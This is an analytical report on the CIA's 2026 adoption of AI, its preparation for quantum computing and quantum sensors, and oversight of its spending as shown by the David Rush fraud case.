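Ratcliffe argued for adopting AI quickly by pointing first to foreign competition, in which he said AI would keep raising the stakes. In that context, he compared frontier models to "digital nuclear weapons". He concluded that the CIA should take "smart risks", experiment and correct its course rather than wait for a risk-free option. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, quotes him making the same argument on stage in slightly different words.

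In 2024, before he became director, the then head of the digital directorate, Juliane Gallina, warned that failing to use AI would weaken the agency's insight, help its adversaries and threaten its relevance. At the SCSP event, Brigadier David Elsen, an intelligence officer at the US military's Indo-Pacific Command, said that failing to adopt AI was riskier than adopting it.

Ratcliffe repeated the nuclear comparison on December 5, 2026, in an interview with Bret Baier of Fox News at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. According to Enikos' *CIA* (2026), a Greek report that draws on the Associated Press, he said nuclear weapons had given the United States a strategic advantage that shaped world politics for decades. He said the country was ahead of China in the most powerful models, though China had narrowed the gap in some areas. PBS News' *CIA chief says Russia won't end Ukraine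 war this winter* (2026), the Associated Press story on the interview, leads with Russia, Iran and Cuba.

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons works best as a point about power between states. A government with much better models than its rivals could break into their networks, protect its own and perhaps speed up its weapons research. But anyone who steals a model's files can copy them without the rare material and large factories that a bomb requires. Companies also sell access to powerful models around the world. An American lead in AI might therefore be much shorter than the country's early lead in nuclear weapons.

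The comparison also fits badly with the conclusion Ratcliffe draws from it. Governments keep nuclear weapons under tight control, and nobody would hand them out widely and fix problems later. If frontier models are that dangerous, the agency should be slow to give them new permissions, even if it buys them quickly.

He is right that waiting is risky, because a backlog of untranslated documents may contain a warning that nobody has read. But every option carries some risk, and how much the agency should accept depends on whether it can notice a mistake in time and undo it. An officer who gets a bad translation of a newspaper article can ask a colleague to check the original, but if a model helps expose a source, the source may be dead before anyone finds the mistake.

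Mistakes are also harder to correct in intelligence than in most businesses. A shop that uses AI to predict sales learns within weeks whether the predictions were good. An analyst who judges that a foreign leader has no plan to invade a neighbor may wait years to find out, and even if no invasion happens, the reasoning may have been wrong. The CIA would need to check for AI mistakes deliberately, because most of them won't become obvious from later events.

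### Claude Mythos and the hacking problem

Ratcliffe didn't name a model when he compared AI to nuclear weapons. The most likely context is the jump in hacking ability that became public in April 2026, when Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and let selected organizations use it to secure their software through a program called Project Glasswing. The announcement came in the same week as Ellis's speech. According to Government Executive, Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of flaws that an attacker might use. Ellis did not mention the model, but he said "the battle of cybersecurity will be a battle of artificial intelligence".

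Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, or turn them into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but found the practical gain in discovering flaws unclear. Finding thousands of flaws doesn't settle that question, because older tools might have found some of the same ones and many flaws are of little use to an attacker.

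The gain in exploitation is enough to worry the CIA. If a model can quickly turn a published patch into an attack on unpatched computers, network defenders have less time to install the patch. At the SCSP event, former officials Rob Joyce and Peter Ranks warned that AI research into vulnerabilities currently favored attackers.

Anthropic's restriction also provided only a short delay. The company released a model of the same class for general use on June 9, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). Ratcliffe gave his speech three weeks after that release.

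This is a strong argument for giving the CIA's hackers and network defenders the best models quickly, but a much weaker one for putting AI into political analysis. Ratcliffe's speech does not distinguish between these uses. A hacker can run an attack on a test computer and see within minutes whether it works, but no such test exists for a judgment about what a foreign president intends to do. A model's skill at hacking is also little evidence of its skill at political analysis.

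### Whether people will still decide

Ratcliffe said in June that "only people can decide which path to follow" and, according to Enikos, said in December that final decisions must stay in human hands. Ellis has promised that "human beings are the ones making key decisions". But Raman said in 2025 that the agency understood "when it's important to have a human in the loop", which implies that for some tasks it isn't important. That is reasonable, since nobody needs to approve every sentence that a program translates.

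Ellis said that AI would help draft analysts' key judgments but would not think for them. Drafting a key judgment, however, involves many choices before the final one, including which explanation to put first, which evidence to leave out and how confident to sound. An analyst who starts from a finished draft can change any of these, but first has to notice that there was a choice to make.

Triage hides choices even more thoroughly. In a hypothetical week, 10,000 reports arrive and 20 of them matter. A program selects 200 for the analysts, including 18 of the 20. The analysts can check all 200 and still never learn about the other two, so the human who makes the final decision does so without them. If the analysts also read 500 of the rejected reports at random, they have only about a one-in-ten chance of finding at least one of the two.

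People also tend to trust a machine's answer too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. Speakers at the SCSP event were especially worried about this where an adversary has planted false information for the model to find. Analysts are more likely to accept a confident, well-written answer when they are tired or have seen the tool get the last fifty answers right.

This means that a more accurate model doesn't always lead to a more accurate report. In an invented example, an older model gets 100 of every 1,000 factual claims wrong. Its users know this and check every claim, catching 95 of the mistakes and leaving five. A new model gets only ten wrong, but its users come to trust it and check one claim in five. They catch two mistakes and leave eight. Users who checked the new model's claims carefully would leave the fewest mistakes. The agency therefore has to measure how well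 people check the claims as well as how accurate the model is.

The CIA has not published an error rate for any of its AI tools, or how often analysts catch the errors. Without those figures, the phrase "a human in the loop" describes who is responsible for a report but doesn't show that the report is right. In GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA’s Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*, Raman asked who takes on the risk and makes the decisions when AI does the processing.

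The longer-term plans make the promise harder to keep. Grunspan and her co-authors describe AI moving from a tool to a collaborator and then to a strategic partner. In the last phase, people keep "final decisionmaking", but AI also "autonomously detects and exploits opportunities" to influence adversaries. It is hard to see how both could be true of the same operation unless a person approves each opportunity before the AI acts on it. If people approve only the general strategy, they leave a large part of the decision to the AI.

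### How an invented source could reach a finished report

Language models sometimes cite documents that do not exist, or cite real ones for claims they don't contain. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, explained in May 2024 that this matters so much to the agency because analysts had to be able to show "with absolute certainty where the information comes from".

An invented reference could get through several checks. An analyst asks a model about a foreign minister's health and gets five claims, each with a report number. Four of the numbers are genuine, but the fifth has the right format and matches no report. The analyst opens the first two reports, finds that they support the claims, and accepts the rest because the draft is due in an hour. A second AI tool checks the draft against the agency's standards and finds that every claim has a reference. The analyst's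 supervisor sees a clear argument with full references and approves the draft.

The mistake can then appear to be confirmed. Another analyst cites the finished report, and a month later a search finds two documents that agree about the minister's illness, though both rely on the same invented source.

A simple program could catch citations to nonexistent reports by looking up every report number. It could also put the original passage beside each claim, which would make checking faster. A real report cited for a claim it doesn't support is harder to catch, because somebody has to read and understand the passage. If the supervisor doesn't have access to the report's compartment, they may have to rely on the analyst's reading of it.

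Intelligence work is especially prone to this problem because analysts expect strange and incomplete information. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), another article in *Studies in Intelligence*, points out that generative AI works best with plentiful, reliable data, while the evidence on intelligence questions is usually partial and contradictory. A surprising claim from a single source, which would make many people suspicious in ordinary life, may look like a typical report in the CIA's archives.

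Grunspan and her co-authors suggest that AI could even "synthesize new data to fill gaps". Engineers often use artificial data to train or test software, which can be sensible. In an intelligence database, such data would need a label that stayed attached in every later search and summary. Otherwise an analyst could mistake a guess for something a source had reported.

Fluent writing makes all of this harder to spot. Years before ChatGPT, the Director of National Intelligence sponsored a public contest for programs that could imitate human-written intelligence reports. Breaking Defense reported that the best entry looked good but didn't make much sense. A reader could reject such a report after a paragraph, but today's models write reports that make sense, so a reader has to check the facts to find out which reports are wrong.

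### Full deployment, limited trials or unclassified use

The CIA can give AI tools to everyone, test them with small groups first, or keep them away from classified material.

| Approach | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | All officers save time, and the agency learns from many kinds of work | One flaw can affect many reports before anyone notices |
| Limited trials | The agency can compare work done with and without AI before policymakers rely on it | Useful tools reach most officers later |
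| Unclassified material only | A leak exposes no secret reports, and analysts can often check answers against public sources | The model cannot use the information that only the CIA has |

By April 2025, the agency had extended generative AI from unclassified use to its top secret systems. Limiting AI to public material would have been safer for sources but would still have carried some risk, as the November 2026 breach of an open-source system showed.

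If full deployment leads every analyst to start from the same model's draft, they may all overlook the same explanation. Relying on one model could also become a political problem. Politico noted that Trump and Ratcliffe have vowed to root out what they see as a left-wing tilt in the intelligence agencies. A slant in a shared model, in either direction, would be harder to notice than one analyst's opinions, because colleagues would be working from output with the same slant. Using models from several companies would help somewhat, although models trained on similar material may make similar mistakes.

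Another problem would appear slowly. According to SCSP's summary of Ellis's speech, AI should free officers from routine sifting so they can spend more time on critical thinking and mentoring. This would help experienced analysts, but beginners learn what normal reporting looks like partly by reading a lot of it, and those who have never done the sifting may not notice when AI selects the wrong reports. Raman's office has helped set up an internal AI Learning Center, whose courses would need to teach officers to do the work both with and without AI.

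At the SCSP event, Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, recommended something close to the middle option. He wanted analysts to experiment widely but keep unrefined results from policymakers. Such trials can be short. According to SCSP's summary, the military's Indo-Pacific Command has paired technical experts with operational staff and put tools such as ChatDIA into use in as little as three months.

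How far the agency should deploy AI depends on the task. Translation and search are good candidates for full deployment, provided officers can open the original and specialists regularly check a sample of the results, including material the program rejected. Drafting key judgments should stay in trials until the agency knows how well analysts correct the drafts. Files that identify sources need the strictest limits because the harm from a leak would be hard to undo.

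In a useful trial, two groups of analysts would answer the same past questions, but only one group would use AI. The questions should concern events after the model's training, since its training data might otherwise include the outcomes. The testers would put a few false claims and invented references into the AI's drafts, and experienced reviewers would grade the results without knowing which group had written them. The agency would learn how much time the tool saved, whether the conclusions were better, and what share of the planted errors the analysts caught. It would need to repeat the test after a major model change, because analysts who have learned to spot one model's mistakes may miss the next one's.

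## Preparing for quantum computing and using quantum sensors

Quantum technology is much less useful to the CIA today than AI is. An intelligence agency's quantum work consists of replacing encryption that a future quantum computer could break, getting access to such a computer, and using quantum sensors. Only the encryption work has firm deadlines, and AI discoveries made it more urgent in late 2026.

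### Why factoring matters

Most secure connections begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that other people can read. They then use that key to encrypt their messages with a faster method. Public-key cryptography also produces digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or a software update.

RSA, a widely used public-key system, relies on two prime numbers being easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product. It is easy to see that 15 is 3 times 5, but a common type of RSA key contains a product 617 digits long. The owner publishes the product and keeps the two primes secret. Someone who found the primes could read the owner's messages and forge the owner's signature. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative, relies on a different problem, which Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically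 relevant quantum computers* describes as finding a secret number that connects two points on a curve.

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of both. A group of qubits can combine a vast number of values at once. Reading them gives only one value, though, so a quantum computer cannot try every possible factor and pick out the right one. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor got around this with a method that looks for a repeating pattern that reveals the factors.

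Factoring 15 shows how this works. Dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the pattern has a length of four. Raising 7 to half that length, or two, gives 49. On either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5. For a 617-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can make the wrong lengths cancel each other, as waves do, so that the right one stands out.

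NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) says that agencies must replace both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Using longer keys would not make either one safe from quantum computers.

### Secrets with long lives

A spy service can record encrypted messages now and store them until it has a quantum computer that can decrypt them, a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later". In a press release on December 2, 2026, the NSA (2026) said that adversaries were already doing this.

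The CIA has particular reason to worry because a source abroad may have to send messages over networks controlled by the government he is betraying, which can keep copies. His spying may also need to stay secret for decades. A man who starts at 35 may still live in the same country at 75, with children and grandchildren there.

An inequality associated with the mathematician Michele Mosca shows when to start replacing encryption. Some data is at risk if the years it must stay secret plus the years the replacement will take add up to more than the years until someone builds a quantum computer that can break the current encryption. For example, if data must stay secret for 25 years and the replacement takes eight, a machine that arrives within 33 years will expose some of it.

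How much depends on when the machine arrives. Suppose the migration runs from 2027 to 2035:

- If the machine arrives in 2057, only messages from the last three years of the migration are still sensitive, and the newest of them has three years of secrecy left.
- If it arrives in 2039, every message sent with the old encryption since 2014 is still sensitive. The agency can't protect any that an adversary has already recorded.

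The agency can reduce the damage by starting with the channels that carry its longest-lived secrets. If it replaced the encryption on its communications with sources in two years instead of eight, there would be six fewer years of messages that an adversary could record and later decrypt. An isolated network inside one building is less urgent, because outsiders have fewer chances to record its traffic.

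An attacker with a quantum computer could forge a new digital signature and use it to install malicious software, although an old recording of a signature would be of little use. The code that checks signatures often can't be changed during a device's life, particularly the code that checks firmware, the basic software that starts the device. A radio bought in 2027 and used for 15 years could therefore remain vulnerable until 2042, even if the agency updated everything around it.

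### The standards and deadlines

Most systems that the intelligence agencies run count as national security systems, and the NSA's director sets the cryptographic rules for those, according to Stern (2026), in *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*, a set of NSA slides. The current rules require these algorithms:

| Task | Required algorithm | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a key | ML-KEM-1024 | Lattice problems |
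| Signing messages, software or firmware | ML-DSA-87 | Lattice problems |
| Signing software or firmware, as an alternative | LMS or XMSS | Hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint |
| Encrypting the data itself | AES-256 | A secret key that both sides already share |
| Checking that data has not changed | SHA-384 or SHA-512 | Hash functions |

A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given position is easy on graph paper but extremely hard in that many dimensions. ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on problems like this.

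New purchases for national security systems must be quantum-resistant from January 1, 2027. All equipment on these systems should be able to use quantum-resistant algorithms by 2030, and the systems should all be quantum-resistant by 2031. Some "high-grade" equipment follows separate guidance, so these dates may not cover everything the CIA uses.

Civilian agencies have similar deadlines. Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed on June 22, 2026, requires their most important systems to use post-quantum cryptography for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031 (Federal Register, 2026). It also requires the NSA's director to report to the president every year on the progress of national security systems. The first report is due by December 19, 2026, but the order does not require the NSA to publish it.

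The January deadline could affect the CIA's six-month purchasing goal. A company that began talks in autumn 2026 and hoped to sign in the spring may have to update its encryption first. The NSA also generally requires independent validation of products that protect these systems. The executive order requires NIST to speed up its part of that process, which suggests validation has been slow.

After buying the right products, the CIA still has to replace the old ones. Stern points out that when 99% of devices have changed over, about 98% of communications are secure, because both ends of a connection need the new encryption (0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98). A partial changeover protects identity checks less, because an attacker who can forge the credentials of one outdated device can pose as that device to everyone else on the network.

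The work probably falls to the Directorate of Mission Systems. It will need a complete list of the agency's systems, including any "shadow IT" that operational units still run for themselves.

### How large a machine would have to be

Qubits are prone to errors, so designers plan to combine many physical qubits into one logical qubit, which lets them correct the errors. An estimate in physical qubits is more useful than one in logical qubits for judging how much hardware someone must build.

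Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* traces early estimates of how many physical qubits it would take to break RSA-2048, the version of RSA with 617-digit numbers. Researchers estimated a billion in 2012 and 20 million in 2019. Physics World reports that the estimate had fallen to a million by 2025.

Three 2026 papers show how much the number of qubits needed depends on the hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* assumes a machine that uses single atoms as qubits. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* considers superconducting circuits and also discusses a design called Pinnacle. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* uses a type of qubit that strongly suppresses one kind of error.

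| Published in 2026 | Target | Hardware | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | RSA-2048 | Superconducting, Pinnacle design | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
| March | RSA-2048 | Atoms | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| March | 256-bit elliptic curve | Atoms | About 26,000 | 10 days |
| March | 256-bit elliptic curve | Superconducting | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| October | RSA-2048 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

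The 10,000 qubits in the atom paper's title are for its smallest design, and the larger designs in its table run faster. Andersen and Greplova (2026) explain in *What do new quantum resource estimates mean for encryption* that a quantum computer needs fewer resources to break elliptic curves than RSA-2048, although 256-bit curves are harder for an ordinary computer to break.

The drop from 20 million qubits in 2019 to 22,593 in October 2026, a factor of almost 900, is misleading because the later design assumes different hardware. The Pinnacle design, for example, connects each qubit to ten others, while the half-million-qubit machine needs only four connections per qubit in a flat layout. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* argues that the half-million-qubit machine is better understood and probably easier to build.

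Existing machines are far from either. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, the internet company Cloudflare estimates that today's quantum computers have on the order of thousands of qubits. Reliability is an even larger obstacle. Samuel Jaques, who charts progress in the field, calculates that a machine whose operations fail once in a thousand times can run only about 1,000 operations without error correction. The superconducting attack on elliptic curves needs up to 90 million of one resource-intensive type of operation alone, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026).

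That paper also notes that the researchers who made the superconducting estimate withheld their circuits and instead published a mathematical proof that the circuits had the stated properties. Others published a comparable method openly three months later. A government that made a similar advance could keep it secret, so the public estimates may be too reassuring.

### What AI changed in 2026

AI has changed confidence in encryption more than it has lowered estimates of the size of quantum computer needed to break it. In *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), AI agents turned Shor's attacks on RSA-2048 and a common elliptic curve into proofs that a computer can check. The RSA proof builds on an existing estimate of about 6,190 logical qubits, which it makes more trustworthy but does not lower.

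On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES. Neither result affected a system in use.

On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. One contains a new quantum attack that an internal Claude model found. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would take far more than 2 to the power of 1,000 operations, a number with 302 digits, even against the weakest versions of the standards. The other three papers support the security of lattice encryption. A panel of cryptographers who saw the results early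 expected others to improve the attack, but did not know whether anyone could make it practical.

The new standards are therefore unbroken, though there is a little less reason to trust them. Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). The panel advised organizations to use the highest security levels and to combine methods that rely on different mathematics. The NSA's rules already require the highest levels of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but both rely on lattices, so a practical attack on lattices could endanger key agreement and most signatures at once. An agency that can replace an algorithm quickly would handle such an attack much better than one whose systems are built around a single algorithm.

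The NSA's call for faster migration two days later concerned a different discovery. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and said the public faced no immediate threat. They still moved their own migration up by several years, to the first half of 2027.

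One cryptographer, cited by anoni.net, inferred from the NSA's instructions that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably much weaker than people had thought, and that the attack ran on ordinary computers. The security company Bitsight read the same instructions as a checklist, not a statement that anything was broken. If the cryptographer is right, an adversary may not need a quantum computer to read some of the messages it has stored. In Mosca's inequality, the number of years until a code-breaking machine exists could then be very small, and the agency would have to migrate sooner.

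### Getting access to a quantum computer

The CIA could also want a quantum computer for itself. The United States has presumably recorded foreign messages that it cannot read, and a large enough quantum computer could decrypt some of them. The NSA would be the more natural operator because its main work is intercepting communications, but the CIA could supply recordings and use the results. Quantum computers may also help scientists simulate molecules and materials, which could be useful for designing equipment or understanding a foreign weapons program.

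The agency could rent time on a company's quantum computer, share a government one or help pay for a new design. Renting is the easiest way for staff to learn, but it may reveal what the agency is working on. If an officer submits a number for factoring, whoever controls the machine can see which key the CIA wants to break. No existing quantum computer can break such a key, so any useful access now would be for training and research.

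Trump signed Executive Order 14413, which covers quantum computing, sensing and networking, on the same day as the encryption order (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026, *New Executive Orders and Government Strategy Advance US Quantum Innovation*). It calls for the development of a large-scale quantum computer (Stimers, 2026, *President Trump Signs 2 Quantum Executive Orders*). Intelligence agencies could eventually share such a machine, but a national program is not evidence that the CIA has its own quantum computer.

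The CIA's more immediate contribution may be ordinary espionage to learn how close foreign governments are to a working quantum computer. Nobody can use Mosca's inequality well without knowing this, and a government that builds one first has strong reason to hide it.

### What quantum sensors measure

Magnetometers measure the strength of a magnetic field, and some also measure its direction. Quantum versions detect tiny changes that the field causes in atoms or electrons. One type uses a diamond with a deliberate flaw in its crystal. A laser makes the flaw glow, and the brightness changes with the magnetic field.

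These sensors can be extremely precise, but that does not guarantee that they work at long range. The heart's magnetic field is barely detectable about 10 centimeters from its source, John Wikswo of Vanderbilt University told Scientific American in *Is the ‘Ghost Murmur’ quantum device possible?*. The signal weakens with the cube of the distance, so it falls to a thousandth of that strength at one meter and about a trillionth at one kilometer. A sensor a million times more sensitive would therefore detect a heartbeat only 100 times farther away, at about 10 meters, even if nothing else interfered.

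Quantum sensors can also be used for navigation. Some measure how a falling cloud of atoms responds to a vehicle's acceleration or rotation, and a computer uses those measurements and the starting point to calculate the vehicle's position. Because these devices measure the vehicle's own motion, their usefulness depends on how quickly small errors grow, not on range. An error of one ten-thousandth of a meter per second squared puts the position about 4.5 meters off after five minutes and 18 meters off after ten. Other systems compare the local magnetic field with a map of the Earth's field, so their accuracy depends on the map as well as the sensor. Either method could help a drone or submarine navigate where an enemy is jamming GPS, but neither would find a person hiding on a mountain.

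### The search for the F-15E crew member

In his June speech, Ratcliffe said the CIA had helped rescue a crew member of an F-15E fighter shot down over Iran on April 3, 2026. He described "a technology-enabled search that only CIA could pull off" but did not name the technology.

In April, the New York Post had reported, citing an unnamed source, that the CIA had used a device called Ghost Murmur. The device supposedly detected the airman's heartbeat with "long-range quantum magnetometry" and used AI to separate it from the noise. The source compared the task to hearing a voice in a stadium of a thousand square miles.

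Three physicists who spoke to Scientific American rejected the story as described. Bradley Roth of Oakland University said laboratories usually measure the heart's field from a few centimeters away, with shielding, and can barely record it even then. Chad Orzel of Union College said the device would also have to deal with the Earth's field, electric currents and the heartbeats of nearby animals. He did not think AI could recover such a weak signal from kilometers away. The Quantum Insider's *Did a Quantum Sensor Help Rescuers Find a Downed American Pilot?* (2026) reports that diamond sensors have detected heartbeats without contact only at close range and in controlled conditions.

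Even the imaginary sensor with a range of 10 meters would be a poor tool for this search. An aircraft carrying it could check a strip 20 meters wide, so covering a thousand square miles would mean flying about 130,000 kilometers, more than three times around the Earth.

The airman also carried a survival beacon, which is a much simpler way to find someone. The beacon may not explain the whole search, since Ratcliffe said only the CIA could provide the technology. The agency might have hacked a phone network, used an unusual camera or combined several sources. Orzel suggested that the heartbeat story could be a joke at a reporter's expense or deliberate disinformation. The method is unknown, and the rescue is not evidence that the CIA has a working long-range quantum sensor.

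### What would show that quantum is a priority

Ratcliffe said that emerging technologies ranked with China as his top priority, but that category is broad enough to include almost anything new. Better evidence would show the CIA spending money or assigning people to a particular quantum job:

- A budget line would be the most direct evidence, especially if it grew from year to year. The detailed CIA budget is classified, however.
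- A contract would show what the agency wanted. Buying new encryption might only mean that it was following the NSA's rules, while buying sensors or computer time would suggest a wider interest.
- Job notices could make the same distinction. An agency replacing encryption needs engineers who can find and update old systems, and one developing sensors needs physicists.
- An In-Q-Tel investment would show interest in a company's technology, but not necessarily the CIA's, because In-Q-Tel also serves other agencies.

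The CIA had quantum-related instructions three years before Ratcliffe took over. In May 2022, the White House addressed a memorandum, *Promoting United States Leadership in Quantum Computing*, to the agency's director and other officials. It ordered agencies to begin replacing vulnerable encryption and has a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, which may also cover other agencies' work.

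Protecting its communications with sources well before the 2031 deadline would suggest that the CIA treats the problem as urgent. Meeting the deadline would show only that it had obeyed a rule that applies to every agency with such systems. The NSA's annual report to the president could show whether the CIA had acted early, if the report gives figures for each agency.

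## Overseeing the money and the tools

The public cannot inspect secret contracts or secret AI systems, so it relies on the few officials, legislators and judges who can. The prosecution of David Rush, a senior CIA officer, shows how much money one person could divert before anyone stopped him.

### Who can look inside

| Body | What it can see | What it can compel | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
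| CIA inspector general | Agency records, employees and contractors | Answers from staff, and documents from outside the government by subpoena | A few reports, usually redacted |
| House and Senate intelligence committees | Classified briefings, budgets and reports | Testimony and documents by subpoena; they can also put conditions on programs in the annual authorization bill | Bills, unclassified reports and occasional open hearings |
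| House and Senate appropriations committees | The classified budget request | They can propose cutting a program's money or attaching conditions to it | A total for national intelligence spending, but no CIA figure |
| Justice Department and FBI | Evidence of a suspected crime | Searches, grand jury subpoenas and criminal charges | Charges, plea papers and press releases |
| Courts | Whatever the parties bring to a case | Disclosure to the judge or the defense, and punishment | Judgments and unsealed filings |

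Of these overseers, the inspector general is the closest to a purchase. The president appoints the inspector general and the Senate confirms the choice, which gives the office some independence from the director. But the law lets the director stop an audit or investigation to protect vital national security interests, as long as he gives the intelligence committees his reasons within seven days. Employees who suspect wrongdoing can also go to the inspector general. If a complaint is urgent, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it is credible before it goes to the director and then to the committees.

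By law, the CIA must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of its activities. For the most sensitive covert actions, the president may limit the notice to eight congressional leaders. Members have to know enough to ask the right questions, and they have few staff to oversee an agency of the CIA's size. AI systems make oversight harder because a committee can demand a model's error rate but still needs someone who can judge whether the test was sound.

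Courts get involved last, and only if someone brings a case. In a criminal trial involving secrets, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets the judge decide in private what the defense needs and accept a summary in place of a secret document. If the government refuses to disclose something essential, the judge can dismiss charges. Prosecutors therefore have a strong reason to prefer a guilty plea, which is how the Rush case ended.

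### The David Rush case

Rush joined the CIA in 2009 and became a senior executive in the Directorate of Science and Technology, according to ClearanceJobs' *Catch Me If You Can* (2026). In May 2026, FBI agents searched his home in Ashburn, Virginia, and seized about 300 gold bars, roughly $2 million in cash and about 35 luxury watches. Prosecutors charged him with theft of public money. Everything in the case was still an allegation when *Former senior CIA officer took home gold bars and millions in cash* (Chappell, 2026) described it for NPR on May 28. His lawyer, Jessica Carmichael, told a court in June that Rush had obtained the gold properly, kept it in a safe and never claimed it was his.

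On October 6 he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud. The Department of Justice's *Former Federal Employee Pleads Guilty to Defrauding the Federal Government* (2026) puts the government's loss at about $194 million. The maximum sentence is 20 years, and a federal judge in Alexandria, Virginia, is due to sentence him on January 28, 2027.

Rush told two main lies, according to the court filing described in *Former CIA official accused of stealing $40M in gold bars pleads guilty* (Associated Press, 2026). To buy property, he invented a highly classified program and said senior officials had authorized it. He had someone transfer about $145 million to a holding company formed at his direction, which he used to buy four luxury properties in Florida. To get the gold, he invented a separate "sensitive government activity". *Former CIA official pleads guilty in case involving $40M in gold bars*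 (WGAU, 2026), which summarizes newspaper reports, adds that he said the gold was for keeping the government running in an emergency. The property money came from a government contractor that expected the government to pay it back.

Prosecutors had earlier valued the gold at $46 million. Added to the property money and $1.8 million in charter flights, that makes about $193 million, nearly the whole loss.

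The plea settled some of the accusations and left others open:

| Accusation | Status |
|---|---|
| Defrauding the government of about $194 million | Proved by his guilty plea |
| Telling a foreign government about a secret human source | Rush admitted it, but did not plead guilty to a separate charge for it |
| Lying about his degrees and military record to get ahead | In the Justice Department's summary of the court documents |
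| Claiming tens of thousands of dollars in false military leave | An accusation in earlier filings |
| Knowing help from colleagues | Not established; being put on leave is not a finding of guilt |

The second row may matter more than the gold. According to court documents, the disclosure could endanger the source's life. Officials have not named the foreign government.

As part of his plea deal, Rush signed nondisclosure agreements and must pay restitution (Williams, *Ex-CIA Official Living in Ashburn Pleads Guilty to $194M Fraud Scheme*, 2026). CBS News' *Ex-CIA official found with gold bars admits to sprawling scheme* (2026) reports that he agreed to forfeit $194 million. There will be no trial at which CIA accountants explain publicly what they approved and why. The Justice Department said in October that it was still investigating.

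### The checks a false program has to pass

The invented program was supposedly a "special access program", which limits information to people on an approved list. Even officials with the highest clearance cannot access one unless they are on the list, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ex-CIA official stole $40 million in gold by making fake spy program* (2026). This makes fraud easier to hide, because a colleague who asks questions can be told that he isn't cleared for the answer.

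A real program of this kind still leaves a trail, and a false one should fail at several points:

- **Authority.** Under a 2009 executive order, the Director of National Intelligence is responsible for creating special access programs that protect intelligence sources and methods. A security officer could check whether the program exists without learning what it does.
- **Money.** Congress has to authorize money for an intelligence activity, and a budget officer should confirm that the money is there. Rush tried to release $100 million from a government contract, according to the filing.
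- **Contract.** A contracting officer should confirm that the new work falls within the contract. Florida houses should have been hard to fit into most of them.
- **Delivery.** Someone other than the person who asked for the gold should count it and control where it is stored.
- **Payment.** Before the government reimburses a contractor, someone should match the bill to an approved order and to proof of delivery.

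The news accounts give more detail on how Rush won people's confidence than on which of these checks failed. Having the contractor pay first probably helped him, because the government's payment staff might not have seen the spending until the bill arrived. He also had real authority and, according to the filing, combined it with "manufactured personal bona fides" so that people would trust his directions.

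Another impostor, Garrison Courtney, had used much the same story. He falsely claimed to be a covert CIA officer and persuaded companies to put him on their payrolls as cover for a secret program. He told them the government would pay them back, sometimes with lucrative contracts, according to an earlier Department of Justice press release. He then got a job at an office that helps federal agencies buy technology. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General (2020) found that he used the office's confidential information to try to steer contracts to companies that were paying him, and falsely cited national security to prevent open competition. Unlike Courtney, Rush was a real CIA executive, but in both cases companies accepted secrecy as a reason not to check.

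Ratcliffe said that an internal investigation had found possible crimes, which the CIA immediately referred to the FBI. This counts in the agency's favor, but he did not say what prompted the investigation or whether the inspector general ran it. The scheme had lasted about seven months. The Washington Times (2026), citing NBC News, reported that the CIA put several senior officials on leave after linking them to fulfilling Rush's requests. The FBI had not found all the gold and foreign currency he had asked for.

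### What delegation changes

Rush made his requests for gold between November 2025 and March 2026, and the CIA announced its Acquisition Framework in February. There is no public evidence that the new rules helped him. He relied on his rank and a false program, both of which he could have used under the old rules.

The Rush case is a poor argument for sending every decision to a senior official, because Rush was one. A junior buyer with a small spending limit could not have moved $145 million. Delegation also makes it clearer who is responsible. When eight people must sign a form, each may assume that the other seven have checked it. The officer who needs the product is more likely than they are to notice that it never arrived.

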